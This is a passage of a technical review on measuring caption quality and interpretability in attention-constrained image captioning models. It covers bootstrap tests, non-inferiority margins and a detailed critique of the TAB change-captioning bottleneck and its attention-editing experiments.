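The procedure draws four images at random, allowing repeats. One possible draw is images 2, 2, 3 and 4, which gives a mean difference of −4.5. A computer repeats the draw 5,000 times and discards the lowest and highest 2.5% of the mean differences. The range of the remaining values is the 95% confidence interval.

Both models must caption the same random sample of images. Each model's scores vary by about 150 points from image to image, but the difference between the two models' scores on the same image varies by only 5. With separate samples, the unconstrained model might get mostly easy images and the constrained model mostly hard ones, and the confidence interval for the difference would be far too wide.

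CIDEr is an average over images, so researchers can score each image once and then average the scores in each draw. This also keeps the rarity weights fixed. If the software recalculated them for each draw, an image drawn three times would make its own words look more common.

BLEU works differently because it adds up the matches over the whole test set before computing a precision. If one caption matches 3 of its 4 four-word sequences and another matches 0 of 6, the combined precision is 3/10, or 0.30, while the average of the two separate precisions is 0.375. As *Out of the BLEU* (2022) explains, averaging separate scores doesn't give the BLEU of the whole set. Each draw needs a new score computed from its total match counts and caption lengths.

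*Cross-Modal Similarity-Based Curriculum Learning for Image Captioning* (2022) used this method to compare two ways of ordering the training examples. The researchers drew 1,000 test sets of 5,000 images from MS COCO and recomputed the scores each time. The better ordering's advantage had a p-value of 0.032 on BLEU-4 and 0.005 on CIDEr, where a low value means the other ordering rarely came out ahead. The technique comes from machine translation, but even there it is far from universal. *The Reality of Multi-Lingual Machine Translation* (2022) cites a survey of 769 papers in which fewer than 30% of the recent ones tested for significance.

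If a model writes several captions for each image, they should be resampled together, as *SPARC* (2026) describes for image-text retrieval. Captions of the same image tend to succeed or fail together, so treating them as independent would make the confidence interval too narrow. Resampling images also doesn't account for uncertainty from the choice of reference captions. *Towards Understanding Sample Variance in Visually Grounded Language Generation* (2020) reports that CIDEr varied much more with this choice than other caption scores did, and that using more references per image reduced the variation.

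Resampling images does not account for variation between training runs, so Sellam and colleagues proposed the Multi-Bootstrap, which resamples both training runs and test examples. They tested it on two methods of reducing gender bias in a text model, with 25 trained models for each. The difference between the methods was significant at the 0.05 level when they resampled only the training runs (p = 0.005), but not when they resampled only the test examples (p = 0.053) or both (p = 0.132).

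### No significant difference and no important loss

A small test set or a noisy score can hide a large loss in caption quality, so finding no significant difference from the baseline doesn't show that an interpretability constraint is harmless. Papers on interpretable models sometimes report such a result and wrongly conclude that the constraint doesn't reduce quality.

To claim that the constraint does little harm, researchers should choose a margin, the largest loss that users would accept, before seeing the results. Medical researchers call a test against such a margin a non-inferiority test. Sellam and colleagues allow for a margin when they recommend testing a difference against a predefined threshold, which is usually but not necessarily zero.

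Suppose the largest acceptable loss is 3 CIDEr points, the constrained model scores 1.5 points below the baseline, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −4.2 to +1.2. The interval includes 0, so the difference isn't statistically significant. But it also includes losses greater than 3 points, so the experiment has not shown that the constraint is acceptable.

With four times as many test images, the interval would be about half as wide. If the measured difference stayed the same, the interval would run from −2.85 to −0.15. The constrained model would be significantly worse than the baseline, but its loss would be within the margin. The larger experiment would therefore give better grounds for using the constrained model, even though its result would look worse in a paper that reported only significance.

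CIDEr matches human judgement poorly for long captions, so a margin in CIDEr points is less meaningful for them. Researchers could instead base the margin on human preferences, for example by requiring that people choose the constrained model's caption in at least 45% of comparisons.

### Quality at several strengths of constraint

A constraint usually has an adjustable strength, such as the number of image patches the model can attend to or the number of concepts in a list. Comparing one constrained model with one baseline shows the loss in caption quality at only one setting. If design A loses 2 CIDEr points with 64 patches and design B loses 5 with 4 patches, readers can't tell which design is better, because design A might lose 3 points or 10 with 4 patches.

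A single pair of scores can also make a useless constraint look excellent. Tapli and colleagues studied classifiers in which one linear layer computes the concept scores and another computes the answer from them. Two linear layers in a row are equivalent to one, so the concepts need not restrict the answer. These models reached more than 85% accuracy on a set of 100 image classes even when the "concepts" were random strings of letters. The loss in accuracy was small because the constraint did not restrict the models.

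Researchers need to measure both interpretability and quality at several strengths of the constraint. The best combinations form a frontier, where a model can improve on one only by getting worse on the other. Gao and colleagues measured such a frontier for text-only models that predict the next token of Python code.

The researchers constrained the weights by keeping only the largest entries in every weight matrix after each training step and setting the others to zero. They started with dense matrices and reduced the number of entries they kept over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each unit had few connections for a person to follow.

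They measured quality by prediction loss on code. To measure interpretability, they wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the network, called a circuit, that could still do the task when every other unit was frozen at its average activation. They considered a network more interpretable if its circuits had fewer connections.

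At a similar prediction loss, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than in a dense one. For a fixed total number of weights, including zeros, allowing fewer non-zero weights made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Increasing the total while keeping the number of non-zero weights constant improved both prediction and interpretability. A drop in prediction quality measured in a small model may therefore not apply to a larger one.

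Small circuits are only useful if people can understand them, so Gao and colleagues also analyzed three by hand, which took about a day each. One circuit counted how deeply lists were nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. They predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list incorrectly, and the model did make this mistake. Dense models of similar ability made it too. Correctly predicting a mistake is better evidence of understanding than a low count of connections.

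The frontier also depends on how researchers define interpretability. As a second measure, Gao and colleagues tested how well a circuit still worked when each unit could only be on or off. The results were noisy, but models with more non-zero weights tended to do better on this measure, the reverse of the result for circuit size. Similarly, a constraint on a captioning model could make an attention map sparser and easier to read without giving users more control over the caption.

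Matching two models on quality can hide other drawbacks. The sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that sparse models remain difficult to keep interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Training length also matters because longer training improved the predictions but generally made the circuits larger.

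A similar experiment in captioning would require many training runs. Testing five strengths of constraint and an unconstrained model, each with and without extra annotations, gives 12 designs, and training each design three times takes 36 runs. If every likely user will have the annotations, researchers could drop the designs without them, which leaves 18 runs.

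## A single attention map between image and caption: the TAB design and its scores

Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues presented the Transformer Attention Bottleneck (TAB) at the computer vision conference ICCV 2025. TAB constrains a change captioning model so that all the information it takes from its two images passes through one attention map per image. The baseline, CLIP4IDC, does the same task without this constraint and shares most of its parts with the TAB model, so comparing their scores gives fairly direct evidence of how an attention bottleneck affects captions.

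According to the abstract, models with TAB perform similarly to the baseline, but according to the introduction, they consistently outperform it on three datasets. The scores fit the abstract better, and some are clearly below the baseline.

### The unconstrained model

*CLIP4IDC* (Guo, Wang and Laaksonen, 2022) adapts CLIP's image encoder to pairs of images. The first nine of the encoder's 12 layers process each image separately. The model then joins the two sets of vectors, and in the last three layers the patches of one image can attend to those of the other. If the patches are 32 pixels wide, an image of 224 × 224 pixels gives 49 patch vectors and one [CLS] vector, so the encoder outputs 100 vectors for the pair. A small language model takes all 100 and writes the caption. The whole system has about 136 million parameters, roughly a fiftieth as many as LLaVA-1.5-7B.

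Guo and colleagues varied how many of the 12 layers were joint, and trained the language model on each frozen encoder. On CLEVR-Change, a dataset of computer-generated scenes, CIDEr was 148.6 with three joint layers, 134.6 with two, 122.8 with one and 90.9 with none. TAB replaces the last of the three joint layers, so it constrains a part of the model that the captions depend on heavily.

### Four changes to the last layer

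Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues first change what each position can attend to. In the baseline's last layer, every position can attend to all 100 positions in both images. TAB instead uses co-attention, in which the queries come from one image and the keys and values come from the other. The [CLS] token of each image supplies the query for an attention map over the other image.

The TAB design also reduces the number of attention heads from 12 to one. This leaves a single weight per patch, so there is only one attention map to interpret. But one head can form only one weighted average. If a car has left a street and a person has arrived nearby, separate heads could each attend to one change, while a single head that attends to both has to blend their vectors.

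The next change removes the layer's first skip connection, the one around the attention step. By the twelfth layer, the [CLS] vector already contains a summary of both images. Suppose this vector is (3, 1) and the attention step returns (0, 0). The layer now passes on (0, 0), whereas with the skip connection it would pass on (3, 1) even though its attention map was empty. The layer's other skip connection comes after the attention step, so it can only carry information that has passed through the map.

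Removing a skip connection could make training harder. *Always Skip Attention* (Ji et al., 2025) argues that self-attention is mathematically ill-conditioned and needs skip connections to stay stable. TAB removes only one skip connection, in a co-attention layer near the end of the encoder, which may be why the model still trains well.

The fourth change is a gate that reduces the output when little attention falls on the patches.

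After this layer, TAB discards the patch outputs and keeps only the two [CLS] outputs, so the language model receives two vectors instead of 100 (or 394 if the patches are 16 pixels wide). The researchers don't list this large reduction as a separate change. They tested the changes only together, so their scores don't show which one affects the captions most.

### The gate, with three patches

Softmax weights add up to 1, so a map over patches alone could never be empty, even for two identical images. The [CLS] position partly solves this because it can take weight that doesn't belong on any patch. But its value vector contains information about the images, which would reach the caption if [CLS] got all the weight.

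The gate multiplies the whole row of weights by the total weight on the patches:

A′ = A_cls × (A_cls,1 + A_cls,2 + … + A_cls,n).

A_cls is the row of weights for the [CLS] query, and A_cls,i is the weight on patch i. The table shows three invented cases for an image with three patches. One patch contains a bicycle that is missing from the other image.

| Position | Clear change | Mostly [CLS] | All-zero map |
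|---|---|---|---|
| [CLS] | 0.20 | 0.90 | 1 |
| Bicycle | 0.60 | 0.07 | 0 |
| Road | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Wall | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Total on patches | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0 |
| [CLS] after the gate | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Bicycle after the gate | 0.48 | 0.007 | 0 |

If every weight after the gate is 0, the output of the attention step is also 0. The language model then receives the same input whatever the images show, so it can only give a standard answer, which after training is that nothing has changed.

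The other two columns show a weakness in the gate, which multiplies every weight by the same number and so leaves their proportions unchanged. In the middle column, 90% of the weight that gets through still belongs to the [CLS] position. The heat map that users see leaves out this position, so it would show a faint bicycle while most of the output came from [CLS], which is leakage by the definition used here. Multiplying a vector by 0.1 doesn't remove information from it, because later layers can scale it back up. Only a gate value of zero blocks everything. A user can set the weights to zero by hand, but the model can only come close, because a softmax never gives exactly zero. If the [CLS] score is 10 higher than the score of each of 49 patches, the patches still get a total weight of about 0.002.

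*Robust Change Captioning* (Park, Darrell and Rohrbach, 2019) introduced DUDA, an earlier captioner that also passes all its image information through one attention map per image. DUDA computes each weight separately with a sigmoid function, so each can take any value between 0 and 1. Because the weights don't have to add up to a fixed total, the map can be almost empty without a [CLS] token or a gate. DUDA's CIDEr score on CLEVR-Change is 112.3, far below CLIP4IDC's 150.7, but it uses an older image encoder and a recurrent language model, so the gap is weak evidence about its attention maps.

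### Two stages of training

Both CLIP4IDC and TAB go through a stage called adaptation before they learn to write captions. The encoder learns to match each image pair with its own caption among the captions in a batch. For a batch of B pairs, the first half of the loss is

−(1/B) Σᵢ log [exp(s(vᵢ, gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(vᵢ, gⱼ)/τ)].

Here vᵢ is the vector for image pair i, gⱼ is the vector for caption j, s is their cosine similarity, and τ is a learned number that controls how sharply the loss distinguishes similarities. The second half of the loss does the same for picking the right image pair for each caption. If the batch has two captions, with similarities of 0.6 for the right one and 0.2 for the wrong one, and τ is 0.1, then the right caption gets a probability of e⁶/(e⁶ + e²), or 0.98, and contributes a loss of 0.02.

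In TAB, vᵢ is the average of the two vectors that leave the bottleneck, so the encoder has to work through the single map from the start. Adaptation takes 12 passes through the data. It also helps the baseline: Guo and colleagues found that omitting it lowered the baseline's CIDEr from 150.7 to 147.5 on CLEVR-Change and from 47.4 to 43.0 on Spot-the-Diff.

The second stage trains the encoder and the language model together for 50 passes. The usual captioning loss rewards the right next word. Where the dataset has boxes drawn around the changed object, Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues add an attention loss:

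L_att = 1 − (A_cls · G) / (‖A_cls‖ ‖G‖).

The target map G has a 1 on the patch that overlaps most with the box and a 0 everywhere else. If nothing has changed, the 1 is on the [CLS] position instead. For the "clear change" column above, the row is (0.20, 0.60, 0.15, 0.05) and the target is (0, 1, 0, 0). The cosine similarity is 0.60/0.652 = 0.92, and the loss is 0.08. If the target were "no change", the similarity would be 0.20/0.652 = 0.31 and the loss 0.69.

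With this target, the attention loss pushes the map towards a single patch, even when the object is larger than one patch. If the model spread its attention evenly over four patches that all lay on the object, the loss would be 0.5, because only one of the four counts as correct.

### What the three datasets ask for

Park and colleagues built CLEVR-Change from computer-generated scenes of simple solids. They made two "after" images for each of 39,803 "before" images, giving 79,606 pairs. One "after" image differs only in camera position or lighting. In the other, an object has also changed colour or material, appeared, disappeared or moved. A program wrote the captions by joining a description of the object to a phrase such as "has appeared". The baseline scores lowest on moves, with a CIDEr of 91.0, compared with 132 to 149 for the other types of change and for pairs without a change.

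Nguyen, Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues built OpenImages-I from real photographs (*Improving Zero-Shot Object-Level Change Detection by Incorporating Visual Correspondence*, 2025). They removed one object from each photograph with software that fills in the background, choosing objects whose bounding boxes cover between 1% and 4% of the image. They then rotated and cropped the images slightly to imitate a change of viewpoint. This gave about 1.3 million pairs, or about 2.56 million in the captioning version, which also includes pairs without a change.

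The captions on OpenImages-I come from only 16 templates: three for an object that appears, four for one that disappears and nine for no change. To write a correct caption, the model has to determine whether an object has appeared, disappeared or neither, and name the object if there was a change.

Spot-the-Diff is much smaller, with 13,192 pairs of images from surveillance cameras. People wrote the captions, which average 1.86 sentences per pair. A pair can contain up to seven changes. The dataset has no boxes, so TAB gets no attention supervision on it. In Guo and colleagues' evaluation, a model writes one sentence per pair and every human sentence for that pair counts as a reference, so the model can score well by describing any one of the changes people mentioned.

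### Scores with large and small patches

The table shows the scores for patches 32 and 16 pixels wide. "Boxes" indicates whether TAB had attention supervision. The baseline never did.

| Dataset | Patch width | Boxes | Baseline CIDEr | TAB CIDEr | Change in CIDEr | Change in BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR-Change | 32 | yes | 150.7 | 149.6 | −1.1 | −0.6 |
| CLEVR-Change | 16 | yes | 144.7 | 153.0 | +8.3 | +1.6 |
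| OpenImages-I | 32 | yes | 296.5 | 302.0 | +5.5 | +1.4 |
| OpenImages-I | 16 | yes | 328.7 | 335.6 | +6.9 | +1.5 |
| OpenImages-I | 16 | no | 328.7 | 324.4 | −4.3 | +1.1 |
| Spot-the-Diff | 32 | no | 47.4 | 37.7 | −9.7 | −6.8 |
| Spot-the-Diff | 16 | no | 47.6 | 51.3 | +3.7 | +5.3 |

With small patches and attention supervision, TAB scores higher than the baseline on both datasets that have boxes. The largest loss is on Spot-the-Diff with large patches, where CIDEr falls by a fifth.

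Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues suggest that this loss is related to the missing boxes and the many small changes in the surveillance images, which benefit from a finer map. Small changes can't be the whole explanation, because the baseline scores almost the same with either patch size. But the baseline passes all its vectors to the language model, while TAB combines everything into one average per image. On a 7 × 7 grid, a patch containing a pedestrian may also contain part of a parked car and a stretch of road. A 14 × 14 grid would let the map exclude more of that. This is a plausible reason for the difference, but no experiment has tested it.

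TAB's gains with small patches partly reflect a weaker baseline. On CLEVR-Change, CLIP4IDC's CIDEr drops by 6 points with smaller patches, and its BLEU-4 drops from 56.9 to 52.9. Guo and colleagues developed CLIP4IDC with large patches, and their settings may not suit small ones. If we compare the better version of each model, TAB's advantage on CLEVR-Change shrinks from 8.3 CIDEr points to 2.3. On Spot-the-Diff, the better TAB model scores 3.7 points higher on CIDEr but 1.1 points lower on BERTScore (28.3 against 29.4).

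It is also unclear how Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues obtained the large-patch baseline. They write that they reproduced it with the published code, but all four CLEVR-Change scores that appear in both their paper and Guo and colleagues' paper are identical to the first decimal. A new training run would rarely match so exactly, so the scores may come from the earlier paper. If so, the two models were also trained differently, because Guo and colleagues used batches of 16 image pairs in the captioning stage and Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues used 64.

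The researchers report no repeated training runs or error bars for these scores. Their experiment with joint layers gives a rough idea of which differences are too small to matter. Encoders with three, four, five or six joint layers had CIDEr scores between 146.5 and 148.6 on CLEVR-Change, with no steady trend. TAB's loss of 1.1 points with large patches is smaller than that 2.1-point range, so it may well be due to chance. The drop of 9.7 points on Spot-the-Diff is harder to dismiss, although that dataset is small and its scores may vary more.

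### Separating the bottleneck from the boxes

On OpenImages-I with small patches, the bottleneck lowers CIDEr by 4.3 points when neither model learns from boxes. Adding boxes to the constrained model raises its score by 11.2 points, putting it 6.9 points above the baseline without boxes. Separating the effect of the bottleneck from that of the boxes would also require the CIDEr score of a baseline that learns from the boxes, and that score is missing.

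Without boxes, TAB beats the baseline on BLEU-4, METEOR (63.8 against 60.3), ROUGE-L (96.6 against 95.6) and BERTScore, and falls behind only on CIDEr. Since CIDEr depends mostly on the object's name, this version of TAB may reproduce the templates better than the baseline but name the objects less accurately. Its accuracy on object names was 86.86%, compared with 88.92% for TAB with boxes, and it recognised 97.62% of the changes, compared with 99.93%. The same figures for a baseline without boxes would settle the question, but the paper doesn't report them.

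In the supplement, Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues do report accuracies for a baseline with boxes, CLIP4IDC trained with an attention loss on the 12 heads of its last layer. They trained it to find out whether users could then steer it by editing its maps, which the next section covers. But the accuracies before any editing are also the closest like-for-like comparison of the two designs.

| Test | Baseline with boxes | TAB with boxes |
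|---|---|---|
| OpenImages-I, correct object name | 89.78% | 88.92% |
| OpenImages-I, recognises a change | 99.97% | 99.93% |
| OpenImages-I, recognises no change | 100% | 100% |
| CLEVR-Change, recognises a change | 95.00% | 94.30% |
| CLEVR-Change, recognises no change | 99.17% | 99.42% |

TAB is slightly worse at naming objects and recognising changes, and slightly better at recognising unchanged scenes on CLEVR-Change. It no longer has an advantage over the ordinary baseline. This suggests the boxes contributed much of the gain in caption scores, although the two kinds of measurement aren't directly comparable.

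The differences are small enough that the choice of test pairs could explain them. CLEVR-Change has 7,970 test pairs. If half contain a change and we treat the two models' errors as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference of −0.70 points runs from about −1.7 to +0.3. For object names, a test set of 5,000 pairs, the number Nguyen and colleagues set aside, would give an interval from about −2.1 to +0.4. Scoring both models pair by pair would probably narrow these intervals, but variation between training runs would widen them.

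The accuracies also measure only part of a caption's content. On CLEVR-Change, a caption passes if its template matches the type of pair, even if it names the wrong colour or object. A caption score for the baseline with boxes would count these errors.

When the training images have bounding boxes, the best available estimate is therefore a loss of just under one percentage point in object names. Without boxes, the estimate has to come from the unsupervised scores, which range from a 20% drop in CIDEr to an 8% gain, depending on dataset and patch size.

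### Does the bottleneck limit the information?

Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues conclude from the small-patch scores that the bottleneck "does not limit the information flowing into the LM" (language model). Taken literally, this can't be right. With small patches, CLIP4IDC gives its language model 394 vectors of 512 numbers each, and TAB gives it two. TAB's last layer computes these two vectors from the vectors that enter it, so they can't contain any information about the images that those vectors lack. Just before presenting the scores, the researchers also write that TAB reduces the vision encoder's capacity by design.

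The weaker claim that the bottleneck lets through enough information for these captions is more plausible. OpenImages-I captions require very little information. If there are 1,000 possible object names, the model has to distinguish 2,001 cases: 1,000 objects that may have appeared, 1,000 that may have disappeared, and no change. Eleven yes-or-no answers can distinguish them, and 1,024 numbers can easily hold those answers. We therefore can't tell from high scores on such a dataset whether the bottleneck would lose the details that a richer caption needs.

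CLEVR-Change is somewhat more demanding, because its captions often identify an object by its neighbours. In one example, TAB correctly reported that a small cyan metal block behind a big green cylinder had turned green, while the baseline reported no change. The attention loss pushes the weight towards a single patch on the block. If the weight did fall there, the information about the cylinder probably came from that patch's vector, since earlier layers mix information among patches. The bottleneck restricts which positions the last layer can read, but each position may hold information about much of the scene.

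Such a severe reduction may do so little damage because the layers before the bottleneck can learn to collect what the caption needs and store it where the map will pick it up. That works best when only one place in the image matters. Spot-the-Diff is the best test of whether the bottleneck loses detail, because it is the only one of the three datasets with both several changes per image pair and captions written by people. TAB has both its largest loss and a gain on this dataset.

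Scores can rise even when information is lost. Dziugaite and colleagues showed that restricting a classifier can help when training data are limited. This could explain TAB's gain of 3.7 points on Spot-the-Diff, which has by far the fewest training examples, but one training run is not enough to rule out luck.

Measuring the information directly would be better than inferring it from caption scores. *Transformers as Communication Systems* (2026) describes a way to do this for vision transformers, by adding a bottleneck to every attention step and penalizing the model for the information that passes through. Researchers can then train models that range from no communication between patches to full attention. The experiments cover image classification and feature learning on ImageNet-100. A similar series of captioning models could show how far this information can be reduced before caption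 quality starts to fall.

### Several changes, small changes and larger models

Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues name several limits of their design. Without the attention loss, the map is much less accurate at locating changes. Pairs with many changes are difficult because the weights add up to at most 1. If five patches matter equally, each can have a weight of at most 0.2, so the map gets fainter as the number of changes grows. Small changes require small patches, which take more computation. Halving the patch width gives four times as many patches, and the joint layers must compare about 15 times as many pairs of positions.

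The design also needs a [CLS] token. Some vision encoders don't have one and average their patch vectors instead. In such an encoder, a softmax over the patches would always assign all its weight to patches, even if the two images were identical. Adding TAB would require either an extra position to take the unused weight or independent weights like those in DUDA.

Ordinary captioning may be harder for TAB than change captioning. A photograph usually contains several things worth mentioning, and an empty map has no natural meaning because "nothing has changed" is no longer a possible answer. TAB also computes a single map before the language model writes the first word and uses it for the whole caption, so the map can't show that "dog" came from one region and "frisbee" from another. In this respect TAB is more like Show and Tell, which wrote the whole caption from one vector, than like the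 captioners that compute a new map for each word.

The researchers mention general-purpose models such as LLaVA as a direction for future work. No one seems to have published captioning results for LLaVA or a similar model with TAB built in. Work on these models has mostly adjusted attention without forcing all image information through one map. For example, *V-SEAM* (Wang, Hu and Jiang, 2025) modified the outputs of important attention heads in LLaVA and InstructBLIP and improved their answers on three sets of questions about images. This method leaves the other routes from image to text open, so its results don't show how a full bottleneck would affect the captions of a model that size.

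## Whether the attention map controls the caption

Researchers can test whether an attention map highlights the right place, such as the object the caption names. They can also test whether the map controls the caption, by editing the map and checking that the caption changes as expected. TAB sends all visual information through one map per image, so its maps should do well on the control test, but this design alone doesn't ensure that they highlight the right place.

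### Passing one test and failing the other

Suppose a bicycle has disappeared from a street scene, and earlier layers have already detected its absence. The last attention layer receives the vector (3, 1). The caption names a bicycle if the first number in the layer's output is larger than the second, and a wall if it is smaller.

| All weight on | Value vector | Output with skip connection | Caption names | Output without skip connection | Caption names |
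|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | (1, 0) | (4, 1) | bicycle | (1, 0) | bicycle |
| Wall | (0, 1) | (3, 2) | bicycle | (0, 1) | wall |

With the skip connection, the map can put its weight exactly on the bicycle and pass any location test. But moving all the weight to the wall doesn't change the caption, because the vector that bypassed the map already contained the information the caption needed. Parallel heads also let information bypass an edited map. If 12 heads contribute equally and a user edits the map of only one, eleven twelfths of the attention output stays the same.

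An attention map can also control the answer and still mislead anyone who uses it to find the evidence. In *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks*, Pandey, Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2022) trained small classifiers on artificial inputs with nine segments, only one of which determined the class. The classifier received only a weighted average of the segments, so the weights were a bottleneck. One model classified every input correctly but gave the relevant segment the highest weight only about 67% of the time. For one of the three classes, it attended to background segments instead and learned that background meant that class.

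### The pointing game and PG+

The pointing game is a common location test. It finds the brightest point of the heat map and counts a hit if that point lies inside the box annotators drew around the object. The score is the share of hits. The test doesn't work for a pair of unchanged images, because there is no object to find and the map should be empty.

Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues therefore use a variant called PG+, which first sets all weights below a threshold to zero. If the images differ, PG+ draws boxes around the remaining weights and counts a hit if any box overlaps the annotators' box. If the images are the same, it counts a hit only if no weights remain. The researchers try 20 thresholds between 0 and 0.95 and keep the one with the best mean accuracy on validation data.

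For example, with a threshold of 0.2, a map with weights of 0.60 on a missing bicycle, 0.15 on the road and 0.05 on a wall would keep only the bicycle's weight and count as a hit. A map for an unchanged pair, with weights of 0.07, 0.02 and 0.01, would keep none of them and also count as a hit.

PG+ is lenient about overlap, counting any amount even if the derived box covers half the image. Its scores can also mislead. They average the accuracies on changed and unchanged pairs, so a map that is always empty or always marks the whole image gets 50%. Without a threshold, a change detector that the researchers tested for comparison scored 49.95% on OpenImages-I, with 99.91% on changed pairs and 0% on unchanged ones.

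### Display choices and a 50-point difference

An attention map with large patches has only 7 × 7 weights, and software has to enlarge it to cover the image. Earlier change captioning work used cubic interpolation, which blends neighbouring weights into a smooth heat map. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues found that this way of drawing the baseline's map always left at least one peak, even for unchanged pairs. They instead filled each patch's square with its own weight and applied the threshold. These are the results for the baseline, CLIP4IDC, on CLEVR-Change:

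| Display | Changed pairs | Unchanged pairs | PG+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cubic interpolation, no threshold | 79.98% | 0.00% | 39.99% |
| One weight per square, with threshold | 84.10% | 96.21% | 90.15% |

The model was the same in both rows. When both designs used the better display, TAB scored 95.13%, 5 points above the baseline. Changing the display therefore affected the score ten times as much as adding both the bottleneck and its attention supervision. TAB's advantage was larger with small patches (96.75% against 84.47%), but location scores from different papers are still hard to compare unless the papers drew their maps the same way.

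### Location with and without boxes in training

On OpenImages-I, the researchers also trained a version of TAB without annotated boxes. All three models in this table use small patches.

| Model | Boxes in training | Changed pairs | Unchanged pairs | PG+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | no | 6.12% | 99.85% | 52.98% |
| TAB | no | 32.24% | 91.23% | 61.73% |
| TAB | yes | 98.40% | 99.98% | 99.19% |

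TAB with boxes is 46 points ahead of the baseline. The bottleneck adds 9 of those points, and the boxes add the other 37. Without boxes, TAB's map still misses two thirds of the changes. Part of the reason may be that unsupervised TAB often attends to the object in the image that contains it but not to the empty spot in the other image.

The baseline's score is close to the 50% of an empty map, so it is weak evidence of where the model attends. If the thresholds apply to the raw weights, as the paper's description suggests, PG+ also favours concentrated maps. A map that spread all its weight evenly over an object's 25 patches would put 0.04 on each, and the object would disappear at 0.05, the lowest threshold above zero. TAB's attention loss trains the map to put its weight on a single patch, which suits this measure. For their editing experiments, Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues trained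 a baseline on the boxes, but they don't report its location score.

Spot-the-Diff has no boxes for attention supervision, and TAB's advantage there is small. It scored 53.5% in the ordinary pointing game, and the baseline scored 49.55%. The researchers also tested the models trained on OpenImages-I on Spot-the-Diff images without further training. TAB scored 87.95% on PG+, which adds pairs of identical images, and the baseline scored 43.75%. On changed pairs, the two were almost equal, at 75.9% and 74.9%. Almost all the difference came from the identical pairs, for which TAB's map was always empty and the baseline's was empty only 12.6% of the time.

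### Editing TAB and a 12-head baseline

To test whether the attention map controls the caption, Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues edited the map in two ways. First, they removed all weight from the patches in every image pair, expecting the model to output a no-change caption. Second, for pairs with wrong captions, they replaced the map with the annotators' target, which puts all its weight on the patch with the changed object, or on the [CLS] position if nothing changed. They made the same edits to the 12-head baseline that was also trained on boxes.

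| Model | Dataset | Correct about | Unedited | Zeroed | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAB | OpenImages-I | a change | 99.93% | 0% | 100% |
| TAB | OpenImages-I | the object's name | 88.92% | 0% | 91.49% |
| TAB | CLEVR-Change | a change | 94.30% | 0% | 100% |
| Baseline | OpenImages-I | a change | 99.97% | 99.97% | 99.97% |
| Baseline | OpenImages-I | the object's name | 89.78% | 89.76% | 89.80% |
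| Baseline | CLEVR-Change | a change | 95.00% | 95.00% | 95.00% |

With its attention maps zeroed, the baseline named the changed object as often as before, so training a map on bounding boxes doesn't give users control over the caption.

TAB's response to zeroing follows from its design, because an all-zero map gives the language model the same input for every image pair. The experiment is still a useful check for leaks, because any other route from the images to the language model would have let some captions mention a change.

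Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues suggest that TAB's single head is perhaps the main reason users can edit it, but the experiment doesn't isolate this. If the edit covered all 12 of the baseline's maps, no head was left to carry the old information, so the number of heads can't explain the result. The skip connection and the patch vectors are more likely causes. With small patches, the baseline's language model also receives 392 patch vectors, which would still contain information about the images even if an edit erased both [CLS] vectors. Training versions of TAB with the skip connection or the patch vectors restored, one at a time, would show which matters more.

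### What the corrections can and can't prove

The researchers corrected the attention maps only for wrong captions, so right captions could not become wrong. Almost any disturbance to the maps that happened to repair a few captions would therefore improve accuracy.

The annotators' corrected map also reveals whether anything changed. If nothing changed, the target has no weight on the patches, which is the same as zeroing the map and always produces the "no change" caption. If something did change, the target has its full weight on a patch, which occurred in training only for pairs with a change. The rise from 94.30% to 100% on CLEVR-Change therefore shows that the map switches the model between two kinds of caption, but not that the model attended to the right place and then correctly interpreted what was there.

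Object names are better evidence of whether the map controls the caption, because the target map contains an object's location but not its name. On OpenImages-I, 11.08% of object names were wrong, and correcting the maps fixed 2.57 percentage points of these, or about 23% of the wrong names. The rest stayed wrong even with the map in the right place.

A wrong location can't explain all of these mistakes. The supervised model's map already overlapped the changed object in 98.40% of changed pairs and missed it in only 1.60%. If both figures cover the same test pairs, at least 0.97 of the 2.57 points came from pairs where the map had already overlapped the object. In those pairs, the edit only concentrated the weight or moved it to a better patch.

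In TAB without box supervision, the corrections repaired a third of the wrong names and raised accuracy from 86.86% to 91.24%, almost as high as in the supervised model after correction. This version is much worse at finding the object, so it had more to gain from correction. The map controls the caption even when it locates the change poorly, since zeroing the map worked just as completely in this model, whose map usually missed the change.

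Two further edits would strengthen the evidence. In wrongly captioned pairs, researchers could move the attention weight to a random patch and compare how many names this corrects with how many are corrected by moving it to the right patch. They could also move the weight in correctly captioned pairs to a patch showing something else, which should make the caption lose the right name.

### Forced attention in an earlier captioner

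Attention editing predates TAB, which Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues describe as the first architecture in which users can debug a model by editing its attention. In *Can Neural Image Captioning be Controlled via Forced Attention?*, Sadler, Scheffler and Schlangen (2019) edited the attention maps of a standard captioner, which computes one map over a 14 × 14 grid for each word. They trained the captioner on MS COCO in the usual way, then replaced its maps with ones that favoured an annotated object and generated 117,798 captions.

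The most effective method, which applied the new map at every word, produced captions that named the object's category in 28.56% of cases. Often the normal caption had already mentioned the object. When it hadn't, forcing attention brought the object into the caption in only 9.00% of cases. These figures are somewhat too low because a caption might say "woman" when the category is "person". Accepting the five words closest to the category name in the model's vocabulary raised them to 58.17% and 21.39%.

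Sadler and colleagues included a control that the TAB experiments lack, an attention map spread evenly over the whole image. Forcing attention onto an object changed at least one word in 88.68% of captions, but only 52.65% of the captions differed from those produced with the even map. For nearly half the objects, focusing attention on the object produced the same caption as spreading it evenly.

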